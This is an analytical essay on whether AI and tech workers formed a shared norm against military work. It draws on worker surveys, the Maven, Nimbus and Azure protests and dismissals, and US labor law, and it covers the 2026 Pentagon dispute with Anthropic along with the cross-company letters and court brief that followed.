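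It is unclear why 40% of CSET's respondents were neutral. Some may not have minded, but others may not have known enough to judge, since 59% were not at all familiar with any specific Pentagon AI project. The Pentagon had tried to reassure them by adopting ethical principles for AI in February 2020, on the advice of the Defense Innovation Board, but 67% knew nothing about them. After Aiken and colleagues gave respondents a link to the principles, more than half said the principles made no difference to their willingness, and almost everyone else said they were more willing.

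The surveys also differ in who answered. Conference authors include many university researchers, who can avoid military work more easily than staff whose company sells to the military. Of CSET's respondents, 63% worked at a company that had held a Pentagon contract since 2015. Those with experience of military work were more positive about it, though people who dislike the military probably avoid those employers. Aiken and colleagues found no significant difference between the East and West Coasts, or between large and small companies, which doesn't fit the idea that people in Silicon Valley are more hostile to military work than people in Washington.

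Low response rates limit what all three surveys can show. If nobody who ignored Zhang's survey strongly opposed autonomous weapons, strong opponents would be only about 10% of those invited. The same assumption would reduce RAND's 71% to less than 1%. Bias that extreme is implausible, but some bias is possible in either direction, because people who detest the Pentagon might be less likely to answer its survey or more likely. Aiken and colleagues tested for this by leaving national defense out of some invitations, and the response rate hardly changed. For details of how their survey was designed, their report is more reliable than CSET's later comparison, which gives 164 replies and a response rate of 1.4%.

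### Whether the objection was a shared norm

A norm in Bicchieri's sense depends on what people expect of their colleagues as well as on agreement among individuals. None of the three teams appears to have asked about those expectations directly. Zhang's question came closest, because it covered researchers in general and not only the respondent's own choices. A person who strongly opposes other people's work on autonomous weapons at least has the attitude that a norm requires.

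Most answers to several of the smaller CSET questions are evidence against a norm. When 76 people chose from a list of downsides to Pentagon work, they most often chose discomfort with how the military might use the work, and few chose negative reactions from their peers. If engineers had been shunning colleagues who took military work, more respondents would surely have noticed.

Aiken and colleagues also asked 72 people whether concerns about the Pentagon had ever affected their decisions. The concerns had mostly affected where people worked and what they worked on. They had less often affected whom people worked with or whether they tried to talk others out of a project, which are the decisions members of a profession would use to hold each other to a rule.

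Nearly all of the 62 respondents who answered said that national governments should deal with the harmful consequences of new AI technologies, and 91% said that companies should. A majority also named individual researchers, but ranked them least responsible. Many respondents could not have followed a rule about military funding, because only 17% always knew who was funding their projects.

Loyalty to the employer may have been another obstacle to solidarity. More than three quarters of respondents trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public's interest, but only a minority trusted American technology companies in general to do so. An engineer who thinks her own company is the responsible one has less reason to join forces with a rival's staff, and more reason to believe a contract is safer with her employer than elsewhere.

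The evidence therefore suggests that around 2020 most AI workers treated military work as a matter of personal conscience. Autonomous weapons are the most likely exception. Opposition to them was strong in both universities and companies, so workers could have come to expect their colleagues to refuse that work too.

### What people said they would do and what they did

In Zhang's survey, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign over military work they opposed. CSET's respondents chose milder responses. If their employer bid for one of the five contracts, 36% would have expressed interest in joining the project, 24% would have done nothing and 20% would have avoided working on it. Resigning, protesting in public and speaking out publicly against the bid were the least popular choices. These figures include the weather projects, but even for the battlefield contracts, the most common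 response was to avoid the project rather than resign or protest.

The 2018 protest at Google looks more like the CSET answers. Nearly 5,000 people eventually signed the Maven letter and about a dozen resigned, roughly one for every 400 signers. If 31% of the signers had left, Google would have lost about 1,500 people.

The comparison is unfair to Zhang's respondents in some ways. They could choose "threaten to resign", and nobody has counted the threats that Google's managers heard in private. Maven was not an autonomous weapon, and Google announced its withdrawal less than three months after the story broke, before many employees had to decide whether to resign. The companies did not give way so quickly in 2026, but signing was still far more common than leaving. Nearly 900 employees of several technology companies signed a letter against two military uses of AI, while Dagens' *Military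 use of AI sparks industry clash* named one high-profile resignation, by Caitlin Kalinowski of OpenAI. The gap between intention and action is too large for these objections to explain. Employees who resign lose their salary, their colleagues and often the work itself, none of which they risk by ticking a box in a survey.

Avoiding a project is a more realistic way to refuse, and it can hurt a company if the people who avoid it are hard to replace. Otherwise the manager asks someone else. On CSET's figures that would usually be easy, since even the battlefield headset attracted about four in ten. So workers can undercut each other within a company as well as between companies. Staff have the most power where the scarcest experts are also the most opposed, and a company would find the opinions of people like Zhang's conference authors hard to ignore.

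### Whether opinion has moved since

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked AI workers about military contracts. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey of researchers, sent out in the summer of 2024. It analyzes 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities and research organizations, and the published results include no question on military work. Asked an open question about what worried them most, about 11% of researchers named malicious use, the most common answer, and one of them listed "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations". An earlier report on the same data, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that researchers "do not speak with one voice" about innovation and responsibility.

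O'Donovan and colleagues describe other recent surveys of experts as covering the risks and benefits of AI, its regulation or the route to artificial general intelligence. Polls about military AI questioned other groups. In early 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reported the views of 111 national security practitioners, and several polls have asked the American public.

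In a poll of 1,976 American adults on February 25, 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 53% thought technology companies should be able to restrict military uses such as autonomous weapons, while 29% thought they must give the military full access, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Only 21% favored deploying weapons controlled by AI.

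That sympathy may weaken when people argue that a rival will build the weapons anyway. In a Gallup poll that Axios reported in *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48% of Americans opposed developing weapons that use AI and 39% supported it, but opinions changed when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was already working on them. The CSET survey gives a hint of how AI workers would respond. Among those who already felt positive about Pentagon work, 40% said a growing foreign threat would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9% of those who felt negative.

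Petitions are a poor substitute for a survey. According to Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026), more than 600 Google employees signed a letter in April 2026 asking the company to keep its models out of classified work. Far more had signed the Maven letter. Opposition may have shrunk, but many of Google's internal lists and message boards are now closed, so the same level of opposition would probably produce fewer signatures.

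## Protests and dismissals over contracts with Israel, 2021 to 2025

Google ended the Maven dispute in 2018 by letting the contract lapse. When staff occupied its offices in 2024 over a contract with Israel, Google kept the contract and fired dozens of them. Microsoft also fired staff who campaigned against its sales to Israel, but in September 2025 it cut off some services to one Israeli military unit. These campaigns are a better test of solidarity than Maven, because staff at competing companies worked together and many lost their jobs.

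### Project Nimbus

In April 2021 Israel announced that Google and Amazon had won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to set up cloud data centers in the country and supply its government with computing and machine learning, according to TRT World's *Google fires dozens of employees for protesting its ties with Israel*. Google played down the contract's military role, as it had with Maven. A spokesperson said the contract was "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads", and Pichai described it as a request from Israel's finance ministry. But KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, found that the Israeli agency responsible for Nimbus named the defense ministry and the army among the bodies leading it.

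Staff had a harder case to make than in 2018 because Nimbus covered ordinary computing for a whole government, while Maven had a single military purpose. A Google engineer could not easily tell whether the army was using Nimbus for payroll or for choosing targets.

Google and Amazon staff first wrote to their managers separately, in May 2021. The two groups then began to coordinate, organizers told Tech Brew (2022). One organizer, the Google engineer Gabriel Schubiner, traced much of the organizing at Google to the campaign against Maven. In October the groups sent a joint letter to executives at both companies, and The Guardian published it. By then, nearly 100 people at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed anonymously for fear of retaliation, according to Common Dreams (2021). The number of Amazon signers later passed 480.

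The joint letter dealt with undercutting better than the Maven letter had. In 2018 the signers could only argue that Google should refuse regardless of what its rivals did. The 2021 signers came from both companies that had won the contract, and they called on technology workers everywhere to join them. But an anonymous letter is a poor way to create common knowledge, because readers learn how many people signed but not which colleagues they can count on. The few hundred signers were also a tiny share of the more than one million people the two companies employed.

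The Nimbus contract was difficult to leave. Google could leave Maven by declining to renew it after 18 months, but Nimbus runs for seven years. A lawyer at Israel's finance ministry said in 2021 that its terms did not let the companies shut down services under pressure from a boycott. In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) cites such clauses and retaliation as reasons technology workers now win less often.

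The campaign, later known as No Tech for Apartheid, found most of its support outside the two companies. Organizers wrote in Tech Workers Coalition's *Workers Against Project Nimbus Calling to Community* (2022) that more than 50 groups had endorsed it and almost 40,000 people had petitioned executives. Ariel Koren, an organizer at Google, resigned publicly a few weeks later, according to Tech Workers Coalition's *Workers Against Project Nimbus are Sharing Stories and Organizing Action this Thursday* (2022). Waging Nonviolence (2022) reported that by then organizers wanted Google to end Nimbus, reject future defense contracts, fund relief for Palestinians and protect its workers' freedom of speech.

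Google used the outside support to dismiss the campaign, telling KQED that the organizers "largely don't work at Google". This fit the crowd at a San Francisco protest in December 2023, where KQED found only a few employees, but Google's own engineers had helped to start the campaign.

The war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, made the dispute much more bitter. In March 2024 Google fired a software engineer who had protested at an Israeli technology event (Michigan Public, 2024). In TIME's *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel*, two former employees said they had resigned over Nimbus in the previous month. Sofia Liguori also cited Nimbus when she resigned.

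On April 16, 2024, protesters held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, for ten hours, until police arrested nine employees. Google fired 28 people the next day. Chris Rackow, its head of global security, told all staff that the company would not tolerate such behavior. Google said it fired the employees for physically impeding colleagues and refusing several requests to leave. No Tech for Apartheid replied that some of the 28 had not directly taken part. By the end of the month, Google had fired or put on leave about 50 people, according to a complaint reported by Claims Journal.

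Only about a dozen people had resigned over Maven, so the Nimbus campaign had far worse consequences for its participants, and Google kept the entire contract.

### The Microsoft campaign

In May 2024 No Tech for Apartheid and a group of Microsoft employees launched No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud service. Their petition asked the company to end its Azure contracts with the Israeli government and to protect pro-Palestinian speech and fundraising at work. No Tech for Apartheid's campaign had now reached the three largest American cloud companies. Microsoft tolerated the petition and took no action against one employee for helping to launch it. That employee's dismissal later became a legal case.

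That October two members organized a vigil and fundraiser at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Security staff asked them several times to move to public land nearby, because Microsoft had not authorized the event and the organizers had advertised it to outsiders. They went ahead, and Microsoft fired both by phone a few hours later (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza*, The Associated Press). One of the two, Hossam Nasr, told In These Times for its article *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* that he had taken the job in 2021 believing that Microsoft was among the "lesser evil" technology companies. He then found that Azure, which he worked on, was providing AI tools to the Israeli military.

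Protests at Microsoft became more disruptive in 2025. In May an engineer, Joe Lopez, interrupted a keynote speech by the chief executive, Satya Nadella. In August protesters occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith, and Microsoft fired four employees that week over protests on its premises.

In May 2025 Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On August 6 The Guardian, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, was using Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls. Nine days later Microsoft announced a new review by an outside law firm. On September 25 Microsoft president Brad Smith told staff that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. He said Microsoft did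 not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel.

The Guardian's article was clearly the immediate cause of Microsoft's decision. The campaign had been making its demands for sixteen months, and in that time Microsoft had fired some of the campaign's members and changed nothing. Within weeks of the article, Microsoft cut off the use that the reporters had described, but not the contracts that the petition had named. Smith publicly thanked The Guardian, explaining that its reporters had sources with information that Microsoft could not get, partly because of its privacy commitments to customers. He did not credit the protesters, but this is weak evidence that they had no influence, since praising people who had just occupied his office would have encouraged others to do the same.

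Staff did influence the decision by giving information to the Guardian, whose reporting relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on interviews with people at the company and in Israeli intelligence. Nobody has shown that these sources belonged to the protest campaign. The protests may have made managers quicker to investigate, because they had already made Israel's use of Azure contentious inside the company. Microsoft probably would not have cut off the unit without the leaks, but the sit-ins were probably not necessary.

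Microsoft's refusal soon risked being undercut by a competitor. Israeli intelligence sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the article and planned to put them on Amazon's. Hundreds of Amazon employees had signed the 2021 letter against this kind of work, but they could not stop it.

### What US labor law protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees, whether or not they have a union, the right to engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". An employer that fires people for such activity breaks the law, and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) can order it to take them back. To be protected, employees must act together or on behalf of others, and they must be trying to improve their situation as employees. Campaigns against an employer's customer easily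 meet the first condition, but they usually aren't aimed at improving the employees' situation, so Section 7 usually doesn't protect them.

The NLRB's Division of Advice, which tells regional offices how to handle difficult cases, applied the second condition to the Microsoft vigil in a July memo, *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026). Its lawyers concluded that the firings were lawful. The organizers had wanted to draw attention to Gaza, raise money for relief and get Microsoft to cut ties with Israel, and none of these would have improved anyone's working conditions.

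The organizers' best counterargument rested on a 2024 decision about Home Depot, in which the Board protected an employee who had refused to remove a Black Lives Matter message from a work apron. National Law Review's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a “Workplace” Protest?* explains that the message grew out of complaints about racial discrimination at that store. Under that decision, activity is protected if working conditions are one objective, even when other objectives matter more. The May petition included a demand about employees' safety and speech. But the vigil invitation was connected to the petition only through a link to a toolkit that linked to the petition, and the lawyers thought this too indirect.

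The employee who brought the charge also argued that dealing with Israel could damage Microsoft's reputation, then its profits, and finally its employees' pay. The lawyers found this link too remote. They added that earlier cases excluded attempts to change a company's overall direction or "influence the product", even if success would affect its finances. This exclusion is the main obstacle for AI staff, whose disputes are almost always about the product and its users.

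The memo does not settle whether an assignment to work on a weapons system is itself a working condition. An engineer could argue that it is, comparing it to being assigned a dangerous task. She would have a better case if she and her colleagues asked for a right to refuse such assignments than if they asked the company to drop the customer. The vigil's organizers were not asking for that right, so the lawyers did not need to decide the question.

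The memo is also not a Board ruling, and a new administration could easily change the position, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *NLRB Advice Memo Clears Employer In Political Protest Firings* (2026). For now the law is moving in employers' favor. The NLRB's general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants the Board to overturn the Home Depot decision. In September 2026 the Board's Republican majority dropped tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

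Workers protesting for a legally protected cause can still be fired for how they protest. The Supreme Court held in 1939 that an employer could fire workers who had seized its buildings in a sit-down strike, which is one reason Google described the Nimbus sit-ins as obstruction. Whistleblower laws mostly protect disclosures of illegal conduct, and selling cloud services to an ally is usually legal.

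### Acting together across companies

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act can protect people who support workers at another company. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court read "mutual aid" to include such support, but warned that the link to employees' own interests can become too weak for protection. A Google engineer who backs Amazon engineers in a fight over pay would therefore be protected, but one who backs their refusal to serve the Israeli army probably would not. Solidarity among AI workers has nearly always been of the second kind.

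A joint strike could also be illegal. Since 1947, US law has banned secondary boycotts, in which a union stops work, or urges others to, to make one business stop dealing with another. The ban applies to political protests too. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, American longshoremen refused to handle Soviet cargo, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held that this was an unlawful boycott even though the union wanted nothing for its members.

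The ban applies to labor organizations, which can include some informal committees that deal with employers over working conditions. It probably does not cover a loose network that circulates a letter, and even unions may publish appeals and hand out leaflets peacefully. Staff at several companies can therefore write letters together, as Google and Amazon workers did in 2021, with little risk of breaking the law, though their employers may still be free to fire them for it. A coordinated refusal to work would do more to prevent undercutting, but it could expose a union to lawsuits and its members to dismissal.

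### Where the cases stand

None of the disputes over Google's contracts has produced a ruling that would settle whether staff may protest against a customer. The first arose from firings in 2019, after employees protested against possible work for the US border agency. In 2021 the NLRB's acting general counsel concluded that Google had arguably broken the law, as Anway noted on the labor law blog OnLabor. That view was more favorable to employees than the one the agency's lawyers took of Microsoft's firings five years later.

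Fortune (2021) reported that Google denied wrongdoing and settled privately in July 2021 with Laurence Berland, one of the five fired employees. The trial over the other allegations stopped for months while the two sides fought over whether the NLRB could make Kent Walker, Google's legal chief, testify. Reuters (2022) reported in March 2022 that Google had settled with six current and former employees, which ended the trial before the judge could rule. The settlement also ended the dispute over Walker's testimony, and later protesters had no ruling to use as precedent.

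The workers Google fired or suspended over Nimbus filed their complaint on April 29, 2024. A charge filed in New York that day, almost certainly theirs, was still open a year later, and the NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024) docket showed no activity after the original filing. The charge looks unlikely to succeed. The campaign had long asked for protection of workers' speech, which might count as an objective under the Home Depot decision, but Google can reply that it fired people for occupying offices, regardless of their demands.

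A second charge against Microsoft, filed in May 2025, alleges retaliation and coercive rules, and was still open in April 2026. The NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation* (2025) docket lists Crystal Carey as one of the company's lawyers, from her time at the law firm Morgan Lewis. She now runs the office whose lawyers cleared Microsoft over the vigil. The docket does not connect her to the vigil case, but that may not reassure employees who are deciding whether to file a charge.

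### What dismissals do to organizing

Abdalla searched American newspapers for actions by Google and Microsoft workers from the late 1980s to March 2025 and found 153. Reports peaked in the late 2010s and then fell. Pro-Palestinian and antiwar protests together made up 14% of the total, with pro-Palestinian protests more than twice as common as antiwar ones. Some of the decline may reflect what newspapers chose to cover, but it is consistent with the companies' harder line.

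Companies could respond this way partly because their staff had fewer other jobs to go to. The Daily Herald reported that technology companies were rejecting petitions, firing organizers and deleting critical posts, and that the industry had cut more than half a million jobs since 2023. In 2020, Belfield had attributed much of AI workers' power to the scarcity of their talent. Leading AI researchers, who numbered a few hundred, were still scarce in 2024, but most of those who protested over Nimbus and Azure were probably not among them, and Google could replace a cloud engineer fairly easily.

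Firing protesters can also lead to labor activism, meaning action over pay and working conditions. *Unlikely Organizers* (Tan, Luka and Mazo, 2025) uses a new data set to show that technology workers' protests over social issues tended to come before labor activism, and that participation in social activism made labor activism more likely at the same company six months to a year later. Tan and colleagues argue that this happens because protest builds solidarity among the participants and brings them into conflict with management. Mazo told Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, that most of those who had protested over social issues had met retaliation or silence, and had concluded that their goals differed from their bosses'.

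This is good evidence that labor organizing tends to follow protest, but weaker evidence that protest causes it, since bad managers or politically active staff might lead to both. The pattern also holds within a single company, so it is little help in judging whether Google's staff would give something up for Amazon's.

For *The Future of Tech Labor*, Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 American organizers from 28 workplaces, including engineers, customer support staff, gig workers and union employees. Many wanted better pay, protection from layoffs and a say in what their companies built. Several mentioned Gaza and cited the Maven and No Tech for Apartheid campaigns as inspirations. One data worker feared that labels they had produced had helped train AI weapons, and had no way to take the data back.

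Retaliation and turnover repeatedly undid the organizers' work. One company shut down its internal chat for weeks after learning of a union drive. Another offered every employee a buyout, and the union dissolved after the remaining organizers and most of the other employees accepted. Workers on H-1B visas, which tie a foreign employee's right to stay in the country to their job, had to be careful about showing support in public. Some organizers had won back pay after unlawful firings, but one thought the cost was trivial for a company of that size.

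Organizing one employer at a time was another obstacle. American unions usually have to win a majority at each company, and one interviewee argued that this model could not keep up with an industry in which companies are constantly bought, sold and restructured. Several interviewees preferred the model of the Hollywood writers' and actors' unions, whose members strike against a whole industry at once. Such strikes would help AI workers with the undercutting problem, but Bansal puts union membership in the technology industry at just under 6%, so few workers could attempt one.

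Sum and colleagues interviewed people who already thought of themselves as organizers, so the interviews describe the experiences of committed people but do not measure how common such commitment is. Three of the four researchers had also been heavily involved in union campaigns. *In These Times* calls the protesters a small fraction of the workforce.

The organizers show one way a norm could outlast a campaign. People who left or lost their jobs met organizers from other companies through the Tech Workers Coalition and at labor conferences, and some used their skills in union drives elsewhere. *In These Times* found that many people whom technology companies had fired for protesting were still organizing with the movement years later. Their former employers could no longer threaten to fire them, but the workers had also lost access to internal documents and the chance to refuse the work.

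## The letter "We Will Not Be Divided" of February 2026

In February 2026 the management of Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, rejected a customer's terms. The US government punished the company for it, and staff at two of its competitors took its side. In the earlier campaigns against Nimbus and Azure, by contrast, staff had wanted their own employers to give up a customer.

### What Anthropic refused

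Anthropic had no general objection to military work. It had supported the US military since June 2024 and was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). A supplier's staff cannot see what the government does with a model on such a network. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the models' uses.

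Amodei drew two red lines, refusing to let Anthropic's models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He thought mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and he did not trust the law to prevent it. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He wrote that weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved might one day be critical to national defense, but that current models at the time were not reliable enough. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

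These limits still allowed many military uses. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy. The limits also allowed most of what Google's staff had objected to in 2018, including software that finds targets for an officer to approve.

The Pentagon wanted an "any lawful use" clause, which would let it use a model for anything the law allows, without limits set by the company. In a January 9 memo, it gave all its AI contractors 180 days to accept such terms, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Alexander Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, organized one of the staff petitions in the dispute.

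Both sides played down the practical importance of the two disputed uses. Amodei wrote that, as far as he knew, excluding them had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The main dispute was over who would set the limits on military use. Parnell insisted that "we will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of military decisions. Anthropic complained that the Pentagon's supposed compromise came with legal language that would let officials disregard the safeguards at will (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*).

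Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Amodei on Tuesday, February 24. Officials warned that they could cancel the contract, or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to get wider access to Claude without the company's consent. They also threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security systems, which would bar it from military work. The government had never publicly applied that label to an American company. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential and the other as a danger. The Pentagon gave him until 5:01 p.m. on Friday.

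Some people who might have backed the Pentagon did not. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who oversaw Project Maven during the revolt at Google, wrote that he sympathized more with Anthropic than he had with Google in 2018. He called the red lines reasonable and said that large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", least of all in fully autonomous weapons.

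Amodei refused on Thursday. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). He gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out (Ma, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, 2026). Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk in a social media post that accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" (Peacock, *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*, 2026). The formal notice followed about a week later (O'Brien and Toropin, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*, 2026).

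Hegseth implied in a post that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the statute covered only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts. Turner writes that Hegseth later backed down, but thinks the post had already left businesses unsure whether the government would punish them for using Claude. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, worth an estimated $200 million, but losing its business customers would have been far worse. Google and OpenAI could see that the same thing might happen to them.

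### Who signed the letter

The letter appeared while Amodei still had time to give in to the Pentagon. More than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed it by 5:30 p.m. Pacific time on February 26, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

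The 2026 signers asked for much less than the Google staff behind the 2018 Maven letter, who had asked their company never to build warfare technology. They adopted the two limits that Anthropic had already set and did not object to the military contracts that Google and OpenAI both held. They also asked the companies to continue refusing, although Google had refused only in part. According to reports that Turner had read, it had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work.

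The organizers said they had no connection to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. Google had fired dozens of people over the Nimbus sit-ins, but neither Google nor OpenAI could fire an outsider. An outsider could also collect names at both companies without either group of employees having to share its list with the other. The organizers verified that each signer currently worked at one of the companies and let signers choose whether to publish their names. About half did, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*.

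Because the signatures were verified, the anonymous half was more useful than the anonymous signatures on the 2021 Nimbus letter. Readers who trusted the organizers could believe the total, but they could not tell whether the unnamed signers included anyone who would be hard to replace.

The count rose quickly over the next two days. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) gives exact figures for February 28, and *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) gives a total for March.

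| Date (2026) | Google | OpenAI | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 26, 5:30 p.m. Pacific | over 160 | over 40 | over 200 | Axios |
| February 27 | almost 400 | the rest | over 450 | Engadget |
| February 28 | 573 | 93 | 666 | *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* |
| March 10 | | | nearly 900 | Nolan |

TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put the total at almost a thousand. Google supplied most of the names because it is far larger. Its parent, Alphabet, had nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI fewer than 10,000, so by February 28 about 0.3% of Alphabet's staff had signed and at least 0.9% of OpenAI's. About 5% of Google's staff had signed the Maven letter. The Alphabet figure understates support among the people who build the models, since most of its employees do not work on them.

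How much an employee risked by signing depended on when they signed. On Friday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his employees that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Engadget. An OpenAI employee who had signed the night before was therefore asking for something Altman was about to endorse, so her signature is weak evidence of a norm. By Saturday OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon contract, and any employee who signed after that was questioning a deal the company had just made. The number of OpenAI signatories rose from about 50 on Friday to 93 on Saturday, so some people may have signed in response to the contract.

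Google and Amazon staff wrote jointly about Nimbus in 2021, so WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* was wrong to call the 2026 letter the first time that staff of competing AI companies had organized together on military ethics. In 2021, though, both groups were protesting against a contract that their employers shared, while the 2026 signers were defending a competitor and asking their own companies to turn down business that it had lost.

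### The other letters

Some Google staff thought that a few irreplaceable people would matter more than hundreds of signatures. Turner had been trying since January to get Google to stop selling services to US immigration agencies, and judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. He reasoned that AI talent is top-heavy, so he might need only ten people, or even one. He picked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and co-leader of its Gemini models, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

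Turner first posted in DeepMind's internal discussion channel, urging the industry to "stand strong with Anthropic". More than 125 people reacted with a heart. He understood that Google disapproved of organizing through large internal channels, so he noted who had reacted and wrote to them privately. The resulting petition asked Dean to "do everything in your power to stop any deal" that crossed the red lines. The New York Times reported that more than 100 Google AI employees had signed, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. Turner says about 250 eventually signed, within a day or two.

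The petitioners asked only for a ban on surveillance of Americans. In a footnote, they said many of them opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world but had left this out to improve their chances. Turner now regrets the omission, partly because he thinks it is a mistake to give up part of a demand before negotiations begin. Matching Anthropic's red lines exactly also made the solidarity awkward, because Google's AI staff are international and some petitioners were asking for protection that would not cover their own families.

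Other groups demanded more than Anthropic's limits. No Tech for Apartheid published a joint statement with Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, the Alphabet Workers Union and the Communications Workers of America, as HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* reported. The statement told Amazon, Google and Microsoft to reject the Pentagon's terms, and called for federal limits on the use of AI for violence and mass surveillance. It also called on the companies to tell workers about their contracts with immigration and border agencies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* described this as linking Anthropic's stand to workers' existing campaigns over President Trump's deportation program. The coalition reached Amazon and Microsoft, which "We Will Not Be Divided" had left out. It is harder to say how many employees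 the coalition spoke for, because organizations signed on their members' behalf.

Founders, engineers, investors and executives signed a separate letter to the Pentagon and Congress that took no position on how AI should be used in war. They objected that the government had retaliated against a private company for declining to change a contract, and asked for the designation to be withdrawn. Someone could consistently agree with them and still want the Pentagon to get an "any lawful use" clause from another company.

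The same distinction came up that week in Paris, at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a nonprofit founded in 2024. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who chairs its steering committee, has campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade. According to Turner, Russell told the closing session that the Pentagon was running an "extortion racket" and that the association would try, if time allowed, to poll its members on a statement backing Anthropic's right to refuse. When Turner asked about Google and OpenAI, Russell said that taking the same stand seemed to be up to them. The association never held the poll or published a statement. Turner kept asking for weeks, so a shortage of time explains the missed deadline better than the silence afterward. Turner's account is the only source for this episode, but it suggests that in early 2026 the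 field had no institution ready to turn a widely shared objection into a rule.

### The court brief

On March 9, Anthropic filed two lawsuits against the designation. Hours later, staff at OpenAI and Google submitted an amicus brief, in which outsiders offer a court their view of a case. They signed in a personal capacity. A nonprofit filed the brief for them (Protect Democracy, *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach*). Nolan counted more than 30 signers, Gizmodo reported 37 in *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*, and two weeks later Lima-Strong and Hendrix (2026) put the number at nearly 50 in *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon*.

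Dean was the most prominent signer. Turner, who had approached him, brought in 8 of the 18 signatures from Google DeepMind and says the number was low because the effort was improvised. Turner's share suggests that the brief depended heavily on personal contacts, while the open letter had spread more widely.

The signers said, as experts, that Anthropic's concerns were sound. In their view, even the best current models were too unreliable to pick and kill targets on their own, and companies should not offer them for mass surveillance of Americans. They also argued that the Pentagon had acted recklessly. If it disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have canceled the contract and found another AI company. They said that punishing Anthropic would harm American competitiveness and discourage people in the field from discussing AI's risks openly.

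The second argument is strong in court because it shows that the government had an ordinary remedy and chose a harsher one. But making it meant conceding the undercutting problem, since the other companies the Pentagon could turn to were mainly the signers' own employers. A court could have accepted everything in the brief and still left the Pentagon free to buy the same uses from Google or OpenAI. The brief defended a company's freedom to refuse, while the open letter had asked the other companies to refuse as well.

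The brief also exposed its signers more than the letter had, because it put their names on a court filing against the government, while half of the letter's signers had stayed anonymous. It may have had some effect on the case. When a federal judge temporarily blocked the designation in late March, she mentioned the chilling of open discussion about AI safety among the harms that amicus briefs had described. But a union of government employees had made much the same argument, and free speech groups, former military leaders and others also filed in Anthropic's favor.

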